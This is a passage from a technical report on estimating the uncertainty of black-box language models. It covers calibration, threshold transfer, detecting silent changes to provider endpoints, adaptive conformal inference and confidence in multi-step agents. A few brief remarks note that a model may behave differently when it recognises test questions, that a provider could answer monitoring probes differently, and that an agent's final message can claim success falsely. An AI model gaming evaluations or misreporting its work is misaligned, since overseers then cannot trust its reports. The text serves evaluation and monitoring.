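AUROC also depends on which questions researchers pool. Suppose method A ranks answers perfectly within law and within medicine, but gives every medical answer a higher score than every legal one. Method B has an AUROC of 0.80 on each subject and on the two combined. If the questions are all legal or all medical, A has the higher AUROC, 1.00 to 0.80.

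Suppose half of the questions come from each subject, and the model is equally accurate in both. In half of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers come from the same subject, and A orders all of these pairs correctly. In the other half, the answers come from different subjects, and A orders only half of these pairs correctly because it always ranks the medical answer higher. A's AUROC is therefore 0.75, which is lower than B's even though A is better within each subject.

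Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, looked for such reversals in 11,019 saved answers from one model, Stable LM 2 12B. The answers came from exam questions, conversations, arithmetic and trivia, and each had scores from 35 uncertainty methods, which form 595 pairs. They split the data in half and used the first half to predict which method in each pair would win.

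In the second half, the expected winner was better on all four tasks in 239 of the pairs. In 66 of these, some mix of the four tasks would still have put the other method ahead. When Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its task, all 66 reversals disappeared. The reversals therefore came from scores having different scales on different tasks, as in the example of law and medicine.

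The reversals also depended on the marking rule. Of the 62 reversals of this kind in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three marking rules the researchers tried. Movahhedrad and colleagues searched for the most damaging mix, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary change of mix would reverse a result.

Their analysis keeps the model fixed, but changing the model can have a similar effect. If two models answer the same questions, but one fails mostly at law and the other mostly at medicine, the method with the higher pooled AUROC could differ between the models even if neither method behaves differently within a subject. Wang and Zhang avoid this by computing AUROC separately for each question set and averaging the results. Someone whose system uses one threshold for all subjects still needs the pooled AUROC, because the system will compare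 answers across subjects.

### What differs between the models

Post-training is one likely cause of the differences that remain. Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested how post-training affects the use of agreement among replies as a measure of confidence. They sampled replies at a temperature of 1, used a strong language model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. The models they tested came from several families and had between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

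Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be. When 70% of a model's replies to a question gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated in any style of answering, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by how base models learn. Suppose that, on a group of questions, a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could predict its training text better by giving that answer less often on these questions, and training should find an improvement this simple. But the model can only make this adjustment if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible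 when the answer is "Paris" but much less so when it is the result of a long calculation. The explanation also doesn't cover training with other goals, such as pleasing users. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument, but its predictions fit the experiments.

Without correction, the majority share comes closest to the true accuracy on base models that answer briefly, but the leading commercial systems are post-trained and usually reason before answering. On those systems, the size of the gap depends on each developer's training, which a black-box user can't see.

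Post-training can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten replies to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a post-trained model. On 40% of the questions, all ten replies had the same meaning, so consistency measures couldn't rank those answers. The entropy of the token probabilities still carried a little information on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

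Agreement alone doesn't show that post-training was responsible, since a model that has learned the answer will also repeat it. But Liu also measured the average token entropy after each stage of training, and it fell from 1.18 nats for the base model to 1.06 after training on example answers and 0.78 after training on people's preferences between answers. Two assistants with similar knowledge could therefore produce quite different semantic entropies because their developers trained them differently.

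Uncertainty methods don't necessarily work better on base models. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that all the methods they tested ranked answers poorly on models without instruction tuning. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' result, because a model can be well calibrated even if its answers are ranked poorly. Nakkiran and colleagues also used short answers, while Ielanskyi and colleagues included code and text written to strict rules.

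A model's writing style may also affect how well a method transfers. Wang and Zhang found that most of the consistency measures they tested did worse on GPT-5-mini than on the other models. They suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which makes it harder for an entailment model to detect that the replies agree. If so, extracting the final answers before comparing them should reduce the difference.

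### Do thresholds carry over?

A threshold has to survive changes in the questions as well as in the model. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested changes in the questions for 19 methods. They chose a target, such as catching 80% of a model's wrong answers, and found the threshold that met it on 500 marked answers. They then applied that threshold to 1,000 trivia questions and recorded how far the share of errors caught was from the target. The table gives this gap, averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%, for four of the black-box methods:

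| Model | Method | Fitted on trivia | Fitted on Google queries | Fitted on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Degree score | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Eccentricity | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | Kernel language entropy | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stated confidence | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | Degree score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | Eccentricity | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
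| GPT-4o mini | Kernel language entropy | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | Stated confidence | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Thresholds for the three consistency measures carried over well between two sets of short factual questions. Thresholds fitted on arithmetic were much less reliable, except those for eccentricity. With an error of 0.17, a rule meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 63%. Thresholds on stated confidence missed their targets on Llama even when the questions were of the same kind, probably because models repeat a few round numbers, so a small change in the threshold accepts or rejects many answers at once.

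Bakman and colleagues used each threshold only on the model they had fitted it to, so their results don't measure transfer between models. SteerConf's results suggest that a threshold could transfer badly. On the conversation questions, a rule that accepts answers scored above 0.8 would probably accept most of Qwen3 30B's answers, which were right 87% of the time, but reject most of GPT-5-mini's, which were right 96% of the time.

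### One method for every model, or a test for each?

The best argument for using one method on every model is that it ranks answers almost as well as the best method for each model. Averaged over the free-answer sets, VPD with five replies scores at most about 0.02 in AUROC below the best method on each of Wang and Zhang's four models. SteerConf and TopK score up to about 0.04 below. These gaps are no larger than the error in a typical test, so a user who runs a small test to find the best method could easily pick a worse one.

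Testing many methods at once makes this more likely. Suppose 24 methods are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.025. The highest measured AUROC will, on average, be about 0.05 too high. In practice, the methods would score answers to the same questions, so their errors would be partly correlated, which would reduce this effect but not eliminate it. Testing a shortlist of two or three methods is safer.

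Combining methods also reduces the risk of choosing a poor one. Bakman and colleagues found that averaging several uncertainty scores noticeably improved performance, and that combining them required very little labeled data.

The argument for testing each model is strongest where the score triggers an action. An average loss of 0.02 in AUROC is harmless, but an ECE of 44% would send nearly all of a good model's answers for review. An average can also hide a weak result. VPD's AUROC on GPT-5-mini averaged 0.81 but was 0.73 on the conversation questions, which would matter most to a company running a chat service. In Agnimo and colleagues' results, rankings changed so much between tasks that a published result for the same model on a different task is of little use.

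Published comparisons, preferably on a similar task, are good enough for choosing a method. But setting probabilities and thresholds requires the model's own answers, marked right or wrong, to questions the system will handle.

A standard formula gives the number of marked answers needed to estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If a model is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 answers. The number is 139 at 90% accuracy and 369 at 60%. The 64 answers per group mentioned for binning would give a margin of about ten points at 80% accuracy.

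These numbers apply to each group of answers with similar confidence. Checking ten groups that are each 80% accurate would take about 2,460 answers, or 82 hours at two minutes each. Few users will do that for every model they try. But a user who needs only one rule, such as "accept answers with confidence above 0.8", can check just the answers that the rule accepts. If the rule accepts half of all answers, the user would need to collect about 490 to get the 246 to check.

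Comparing how well two methods rank answers is harder on strong models, because the precision depends mainly on the number of wrong answers. With 500 marked answers and a true AUROC of 0.80, the margin of error is roughly 0.05 if the model is right 80% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, there are only 25 errors and the margin is closer to 0.1. Adding harder questions produces more errors, but it also changes the mix of questions, which may change which method ranks answers better.

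The marked answers can be used to train a method as well as test it. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) use them to train a simple classifier, pointing out that anyone deploying a system has to evaluate it on their own data anyway. The classifier uses the existing uncertainty scores, and whether the model was right on similar questions, to predict whether a new answer is right. It consistently did better than the original scores and needs little extra computation, but the user must keep some marked answers out of training for the test, or the classifier will look better than it is.

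## What happens when the system behind the interface changes?

A user who marks a few hundred answers and fits a threshold learns how the system behaved while it produced those answers. The provider can change that system the next day, and the user's requests will still go through under the same model name. Any part of the system can drift in this way:

| What changes | Effect on an earlier estimate |
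|---|---|
| Weights | After retraining, the model may know different facts and repeat different errors. |
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | An instruction to be brief or to sound helpful can shift stated confidence while the model's knowledge stays the same. |
| Routing between models | A weaker model may write some of the answers, so one score covers two error rates. |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to save money can tip close choices between tokens and alter how far replies agree. |
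| Search results | The model reads different pages, and ten replies may agree because they all rely on one wrong page. |
| Safety filters | Refusals replace some answers, so the remaining answers come from a different mix of questions. |

Changes in routing can also be hard to spot. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time when the usual model writes them and 60% when a cheaper one does. If the cheaper model starts writing a third of these answers, their accuracy falls to 80%, but the stated confidence stays at 0.9. Routing also affects repeated sampling, because ten replies from two models may disagree even if each model gives the same answer every time.

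Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt, because of rogue employees or a bad update. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

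### What dated versions fix

Many providers offer dated versions of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to signal that the model will stay the same. Dated versions mainly protect users against retraining. They don't prevent infrastructure bugs, changes to web pages, or new kinds of questions from users. The provider may also withdraw a version, in which case the user has to refit any thresholds on its replacement.

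Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models stay stable between releases. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which one provider serves one model) and compared the token probabilities that came back. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they had watched for a combined 6.9 years. If changes happen at random, this result is compatible with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers also required strong evidence before reporting a change, so they may have missed small ones. The method needs token probabilities, so it can't check the newest models that don't return them.

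### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

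*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objects that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When given 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The paper argues that neither version could really do the task and that only their habit of guessing had changed. It distinguishes a model's capability, which comes from long and expensive training, from its behaviour, which developers adjust often and cheaply.

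Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. If GPT-4 again got 97.6% of the primes right in March, it got about 70% of the composites right. This may not contradict the critics, because about two-thirds of the composites in the test's range end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could have scored almost as well by looking only at the last digit. The critics had left out numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut.

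The June version of GPT-4 had also stopped showing its reasoning. The prompt still asked it to think step by step, but its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. On a second task, which involved squaring and adding digits, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and it again stopped showing its reasoning. The objection about primes doesn't apply to this task, but the March version had scored only about 27% on it when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Most of the drop could therefore come from GPT-4 no longer writing out its reasoning.

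A confidence estimate describes a model's behaviour, so it can fail when that behaviour changes, even if the underlying ability is intact. On the revised figures, when GPT-4 answered "composite", it was right about 97% of the time in March but only 51% of the time in June. The June version gave this answer to almost every question, so repeated samples would usually have agreed almost perfectly. A developer who had fitted probabilities to the March version would have trusted the June version's "composite" answers far too much.

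Because each version was labeled with a date, developers could keep using the March one, though the critics note that OpenAI maintained such versions for only a few months.

### Ten weeks of the same questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a longer test in 2026. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes how staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They marked the responses to 22 questions by hand, using criteria that included accuracy, consistency and whether the information was current. These questions covered simple facts and contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

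Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

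A model can get a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday even if the provider changed nothing. If an unchanged model gets a question right 80% of the time, there is a 32% chance that it will be right on one day and wrong on the other. Asking the question ten times each day would help to separate chance from a real change.

The facts can also change while a chatbot keeps giving the same answer for months. Its replies still agree and its stated confidence may still be high, so comparing old outputs with new ones won't show that the answer is outdated. The user has to check the answers against up-to-date sources and update the answer key for any question they ask repeatedly.

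### Comparing old and new replies

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the distance between the sets with

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity between pairs of replies, leaving out comparisons of a reply with itself. The distance is large if replies resemble others from the same period more than they resemble those from the other period.

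Suppose the model that named Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once now names Canberra three times, Sydney six times and Melbourne once. If identical cities have a similarity of 1 and different cities 0, the average similarity is 0.40 within each set of replies and 0.37 between the sets, so D is 0.06. To check whether chance could explain this, the user pools the twenty replies, randomly splits them into two groups of ten many times, and counts how often D is at least 0.06. This happens in 26% of the splits, so even this apparent reversal could easily be chance.

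Using many prompts makes the test stronger. Gao and colleagues drew about ten replies to each of 25 prompts and measured the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where both had the same token. In simulations, their test typically detected rounded weights or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77% of the time. It almost always detected a switch to a different model, except when both models were from the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

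They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from the reference, some by more than if the provider had switched to a different model. A user of a closed model has no such reference but can compare the endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones.

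These tests are a poor guide to how much accuracy has changed. On a set of coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. The user still has to grade new answers after a test detects a change, because the update may have made the answers better, worse or just differently worded.

### Cheaper and more frequent tests

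Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reduce the cost by using "border inputs", short prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied at a temperature of 0. Even a tiny change in the weights can make the model return the same one every time. To find such prompts, they send random ones three times each and keep those that produce different replies. An unchanged model still gives three identical replies to an evenly balanced prompt a quarter of the time, so they use five prompts and average the results.

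This method detected deliberate changes to small models with an AUROC of 0.9, for about $2.20 a year with hourly checks. The best earlier black-box method scored 0.61 at the same cost. Over 23 days, the new method flagged lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. But the method works best at the lowest temperature and requires access to the first token the model writes, so it can't be used on many leading models, which have a fixed temperature or hidden reasoning.

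*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on near-ties. Every few hours, the system sends 800 short requests, turns the replies into embeddings and compares them with an earlier set. In trials, it detected a new model, different software or rounded weights at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, it monitored several providers of the same Kimi K2 model. Almost every check of DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of Moonshot, the model's developer, detected no changes. Another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm in December coincided with a switch of hardware after a machine failed.

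Resellers may also send requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) reports that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the official versions. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers the harder case where only a small share of requests goes to the substitute. Its method requires a local copy of the advertised model, so it works only if the weights are public.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Any ordinary test will eventually give one if the user repeats it for long enough (Farran, 2026, *When Your Model Stops Working*). If daily tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common rolling test raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

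A better approach is to keep a running score of the evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the user stops, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Leshin and colleagues use this kind of method, and Farran applies one directly to calibration.

### Marking answers again

To find out whether accuracy has fallen, the user has to mark new answers. If accuracy was p₀ and is now p₁, the number needed is

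n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

If the old accuracy is known exactly, a user needs about 137 marked answers to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. At two minutes each, marking them takes roughly four and a half hours. If the user also has to estimate the old accuracy from a sample, they need about 293 answers from before the change and another 293 from after it.

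Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 530 answers. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a model that is right only half the time, accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, and detecting that takes about 1,440 answers. Asking the same questions in both periods can reduce these numbers, because differences in question difficulty no longer add noise.

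Accuracy can also stay at 80% while the confidence scores become useless, so the user should check the scores against the new marks as well. Monitoring the scores of unmarked answers takes almost no effort. If a rule that used to accept half of all answers suddenly accepts 80%, something has changed, though it could be the questions rather than the system.

If a language model marks the answers, it may change too. The user can check this by having it mark a fixed set of old answers again, since any difference between the old and new marks must come from the marking model. The model being tested may also behave differently in ordinary use if it recognises test questions.

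### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

Standard conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which an update can break. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès (2021) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, doesn't need this assumption, because it corrects the threshold as results come in:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the error rate the user wants, and α(t) is the rate used to build the answer set for question t. The value of err(t) is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step.

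With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss. In the earlier example with 99 marked questions, one miss moves the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 92nd. The sets then start to include answers that appear in fewer than three of ten replies.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates over T questions:

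average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

The value of α(t) can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the set contains every possible answer and can't miss when α(t) is 0 or below, and is empty and must miss when α(t) is 1 or above. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows. If α(t) starts at 0.1 with the settings above, the average error rate over 1,000 questions must lie between 5.5% and 10.6%, whatever the provider does to the model.

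As with the standard method, no threshold can help a black-box user if the right answer never appears among the sampled replies. To keep the guarantee when α(t) reaches 0, the system has to do something else, such as passing the question to a person, and count that as a success.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of questions. An error rate of 10% over 1,000 questions allows 100 misses, and 30 of them could fall in the 100 questions after an update. A larger γ speeds up the recovery but makes the sets grow and shrink more in response to chance.

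The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each set contained the right answer. This is easy to get for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but nobody marks most answers to legal or medical questions. Suppose an update raises the miss rate to 30%. At first, α(t) falls by an average of 0.004 per marked question, so it takes at least 15 marked questions to fall from 0.10 to 0.04. If the user marks only one question in twenty, the adjustment takes about 300 questions, and many of their sets will be too small.

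### What only the provider can supply

All of these methods use past outputs, so they can't certify a system that may have changed since the last check. Hourly monitoring of token probabilities found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing in any 30 days. The border-input method flagged changes on 15% of its endpoints in 23 days. Neither figure is a good estimate for the leading commercial models, because most of the changes in the first study affected models with public weights, and the second study monitored mostly cheap endpoints.

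More frequent checks shorten the time in which a change could go unnoticed, but don't eliminate it. Chauvin and colleagues note in their study of token probabilities that a provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and give consistent replies only to those.

Some assurance therefore has to come from the provider. It could announce changes to prompts, filters and routing as well as weights, keep dated versions available long enough for users to test their replacements, and state in each reply which model and settings produced it. Users often can't get this information even if they ask. When Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and the other two said they couldn't share details.

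Cryptographic proofs could show that a reply came from a particular model, so users wouldn't have to trust the provider's claim. But Chauvin and colleagues cite a method that takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for ordinary use. Faster methods exist, but they too need the provider's cooperation.

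## Can uncertainty be tracked while an AI agent acts over many steps?

An AI agent changes its own inputs as it works, even if the provider changes nothing. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, reads what they return and decides what to do next. It usually keeps earlier messages and results in memory, so a wrong date in step 2 can still cause errors in step 15. Often nobody knows whether the task succeeded until the end. A user can ask for the capital of Australia ten times to see how often the answers agree, but can't test a booking cancellation this way because the first one takes effect.

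Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, write the uncertainty of a whole run as a sum:

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(aᵢ) + U(oᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the agent's i-th action, oᵢ is what a tool or the user sends back, and each term depends on what came before. Most methods estimate only the action terms and don't account for an agent's ability to reduce its own uncertainty. An agent that doesn't know the travel dates can ask for them, so early uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean the run will fail.

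### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, and one failure makes the whole task fail. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 95% per step, it would be 36%.

The steps of a real run aren't independent, so multiplying their success probabilities can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin toss. If two steps each succeed half the time, the product is 1/4. But if both succeed when the same toss lands heads, the run succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. A positive correlation between the steps raises the chance that both succeed above the product, and a negative one lowers it.

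Mistakes that spread to later steps make the correlation positive. The effect on the 67% figure depends on how the 98% was measured. If 98% is the success rate of steps that follow only correct steps, 67% is exact, because the run has already failed by the time the first mistake spreads. If 98% is an average over all steps, 67% is too low, because the failed steps are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose each step after a mistake has a 50% chance of being right. For the average to be 98%, steps with no mistake before them must succeed about 99.65% of the time, and 93% of runs then succeed.

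Lin and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates always underestimated the share of runs without a mistake.

A failed step does not have to ruin the run if a later check catches the mistake. If the agent repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, the effective reliability of each step rises from 98% to 99%, and the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 67% to 82%. Multiplying the success rates of the steps can also give too high an estimate, because a completed step can make a later one fail. For example, an agent may book the cheapest flight and leave too little time for the connection it has to book next.

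### One function call

Agents usually act by writing function calls, short pieces of code that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as the city and number of nights for a booking. Software can request ten versions of a call and compare them before running any, so sampling is safe even if the action can't be undone.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 requests, some of which required choosing among several functions or making several calls. For each request, each model wrote one answer at temperature 0 and ten more at temperature 1. The researchers compared the temperature-0 answer with a reference answer.

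They grouped the ten samples in two ways. Exact matching groups calls only if their text is identical. Matching by code structure ignores differences that don't affect the call, such as the order of named arguments. Suppose six calls give the city and then the number of nights, three give the same values in the reverse order, and one gives a different number of nights. Exact matching makes groups of six, three and one, with an entropy of 0.90 nats, while matching by structure makes groups of nine and one, with an entropy of 0.33 nats.

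The researchers scored each set of groups by entropy and by majority share. These are AUROCs averaged over the eight models:

| Requests | Entropy, exact match | Majority share, exact match | Entropy, code structure | Majority share, code structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, one call | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Several functions, one call | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One function, several calls | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
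| Several functions, several calls | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| All four combined | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Majority share did about as well as entropy throughout. Matching calls by structure helped a little on most requests, but not when the researchers added requests that no available function could satisfy. An ordinary entailment model grouped the calls much worse than exact matching did.

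Samples vary less in function calls than in ordinary text, so sampling provides less evidence of uncertainty. The models gave their tokens an average probability of 0.97 in function calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to general questions, and ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups, compared with 6.4. In one example, a model added an unwanted year to a request for the value of a sculpture, and every sample contained the same mistake. A score that added up the token probabilities of a single answer did slightly better than sampling, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined requests.

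A good result on a single call is weak evidence about a run of twenty. In these tests, the prompt contained all the functions, no tool returned a result that could mislead the next call, and no early mistake could spread. The models were also small. Ye and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because most don't return token probabilities, although the two scores in the table don't need those probabilities.

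### Comparing whole runs

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods, all on question answering. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapted several of the same ideas to complete agent runs. They tested five models, from Qwen2.5 7B to MiniMax-M3, on 200 multi-step function-calling tasks and 278 customer-service tasks. The customer-service tasks came from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. For each task, they scored one run at temperature 0 by comparing it with three more runs at 0.7.

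One of their measures compares the sets of action types in two runs:

similarity = action types in both runs / action types in either run

One run might look up a booking, change a flight and send a message, while another looks up the booking, cancels the flight and sends a message. The two runs share two of four action types, so they score 0.5. The measure ignores arguments, so a refund of $50 counts the same as a refund of $500. Another measure uses a second model to judge whether two transcripts reached the same outcome.

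This table gives the best AUROC within each family of methods, averaged over the combinations of model and task set:

| Signal | Extra work per task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final messages | Three runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement of actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Same outcome, according to a second model | Three runs and three judgments | 0.69 |
| The agent's assessment of its own transcript | One call | 0.69 |
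| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |

The comparison favours families with many versions, because it uses each family's best version every time. The figure for actions comes from the best of four measures and the figure for outcomes from only one, so judging outcomes may be the better method. Self-assessment had two versions, one of which needs token probabilities.

Final messages probably did worst because they give only the agent's own account of what it did. Two runs can both end with "Your refund is complete" even if only one refunded the right customer.

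No method worked in every setting. Comparing outcomes gave an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5 9B on airline tasks, though this estimate is based on only 13 failed runs. For GPT-4o mini on telephone tasks, the AUROC was 0.34. GPT-4o mini completed just 11% of those tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, whose outcomes can still agree. The text-only self-assessment asks the model whether the run succeeded and how likely that judgment is to be right. Its AUROC on airline tasks ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across models.

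Repeating a run requires a copy of the environment that can be reset each time. A benchmark has one, but a company that lets an agent send emails or make payments may not. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried a test that needs less computation, keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only the next action. With GPT-4o mini on airline tasks, its AUROC was at most 0.59. Much of the useful disagreement between runs seems to appear only when they continue and different actions lead to different results. Some of it may also come from the simulated customer, who responds differently when the agent acts differently.

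### Combining the scores of single steps

If an agent states its confidence at every step, the user needs a rule to turn those numbers into one score. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests three rules, the last value, the average and the minimum, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Multiplying the values is a fourth. Suppose an agent's confidence over five steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95:

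| Rule | Score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.95 | Ignores the doubtful third step |
| Average | 0.81 | Hides one bad step in a long run |
| Minimum | 0.40 | Lets one harmless doubt outweigh everything else |
| Product | 0.28 | Falls with every step and treats the steps as independent |

Oh and colleagues averaged stated confidence over the turns of τ²-bench conversations. For GPT-4.1, this average had an AUROC of 0.58 on shop tasks and 0.69 on telephone tasks. For Kimi K2.5, the AUROC was 0.52 and 0.58. However, Kimi K2.5 completed 96.5% of the telephone tasks, so there were very few failures to rank.

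The rule for combining step scores into one score for the run can matter more than which score is used. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests of Qwen3.5 9B on telephone tasks, one token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the steps and 0.23 when taken only from the first step. The best rule differed between models and tasks, so a user would have to choose one by testing on marked runs of the same kind.

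Other methods try to model how steps affect one another. *UProp* (2025) splits the uncertainty of each decision into a part from the current situation and a part inherited from earlier decisions. In tests that included operating-system tasks, the inherited part mattered for estimating the total uncertainty. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), is trained on runs marked as successes or failures to turn the pattern of confidence over a run into a probability of success. It uses token probabilities, so a black-box user can't apply it directly, but could in principle fit a similar model to stated confidences.

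### Forecasting success during a run

All these scores are computed after a run ends, which is too late to prevent a mistake. Lin and colleagues tested forecasts made during the run. They had Qwen2.5 32B answer 300 questions by searching for information, with a limit of six steps. At every step, the agent stated the chance that its final answer would be right.

The calibration error over all steps together was 0.125, but the agent went from underconfident to overconfident as the runs continued. At the first step, its stated chance of success averaged about 49%, while 66% of the runs went on to succeed. At the sixth, it averaged about 45%, but only 13% of the 15 runs still going succeeded. Easy questions had finished early and most of the remaining runs were going to fail, but the agent had barely lowered its stated chance of success.

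Fitting one recalibration function to all the steps cut the overall error to 0.028 but barely changed the overconfidence at later steps. Fitting a separate function for each step would address that, but the 15 runs at step six are too few to fit one.

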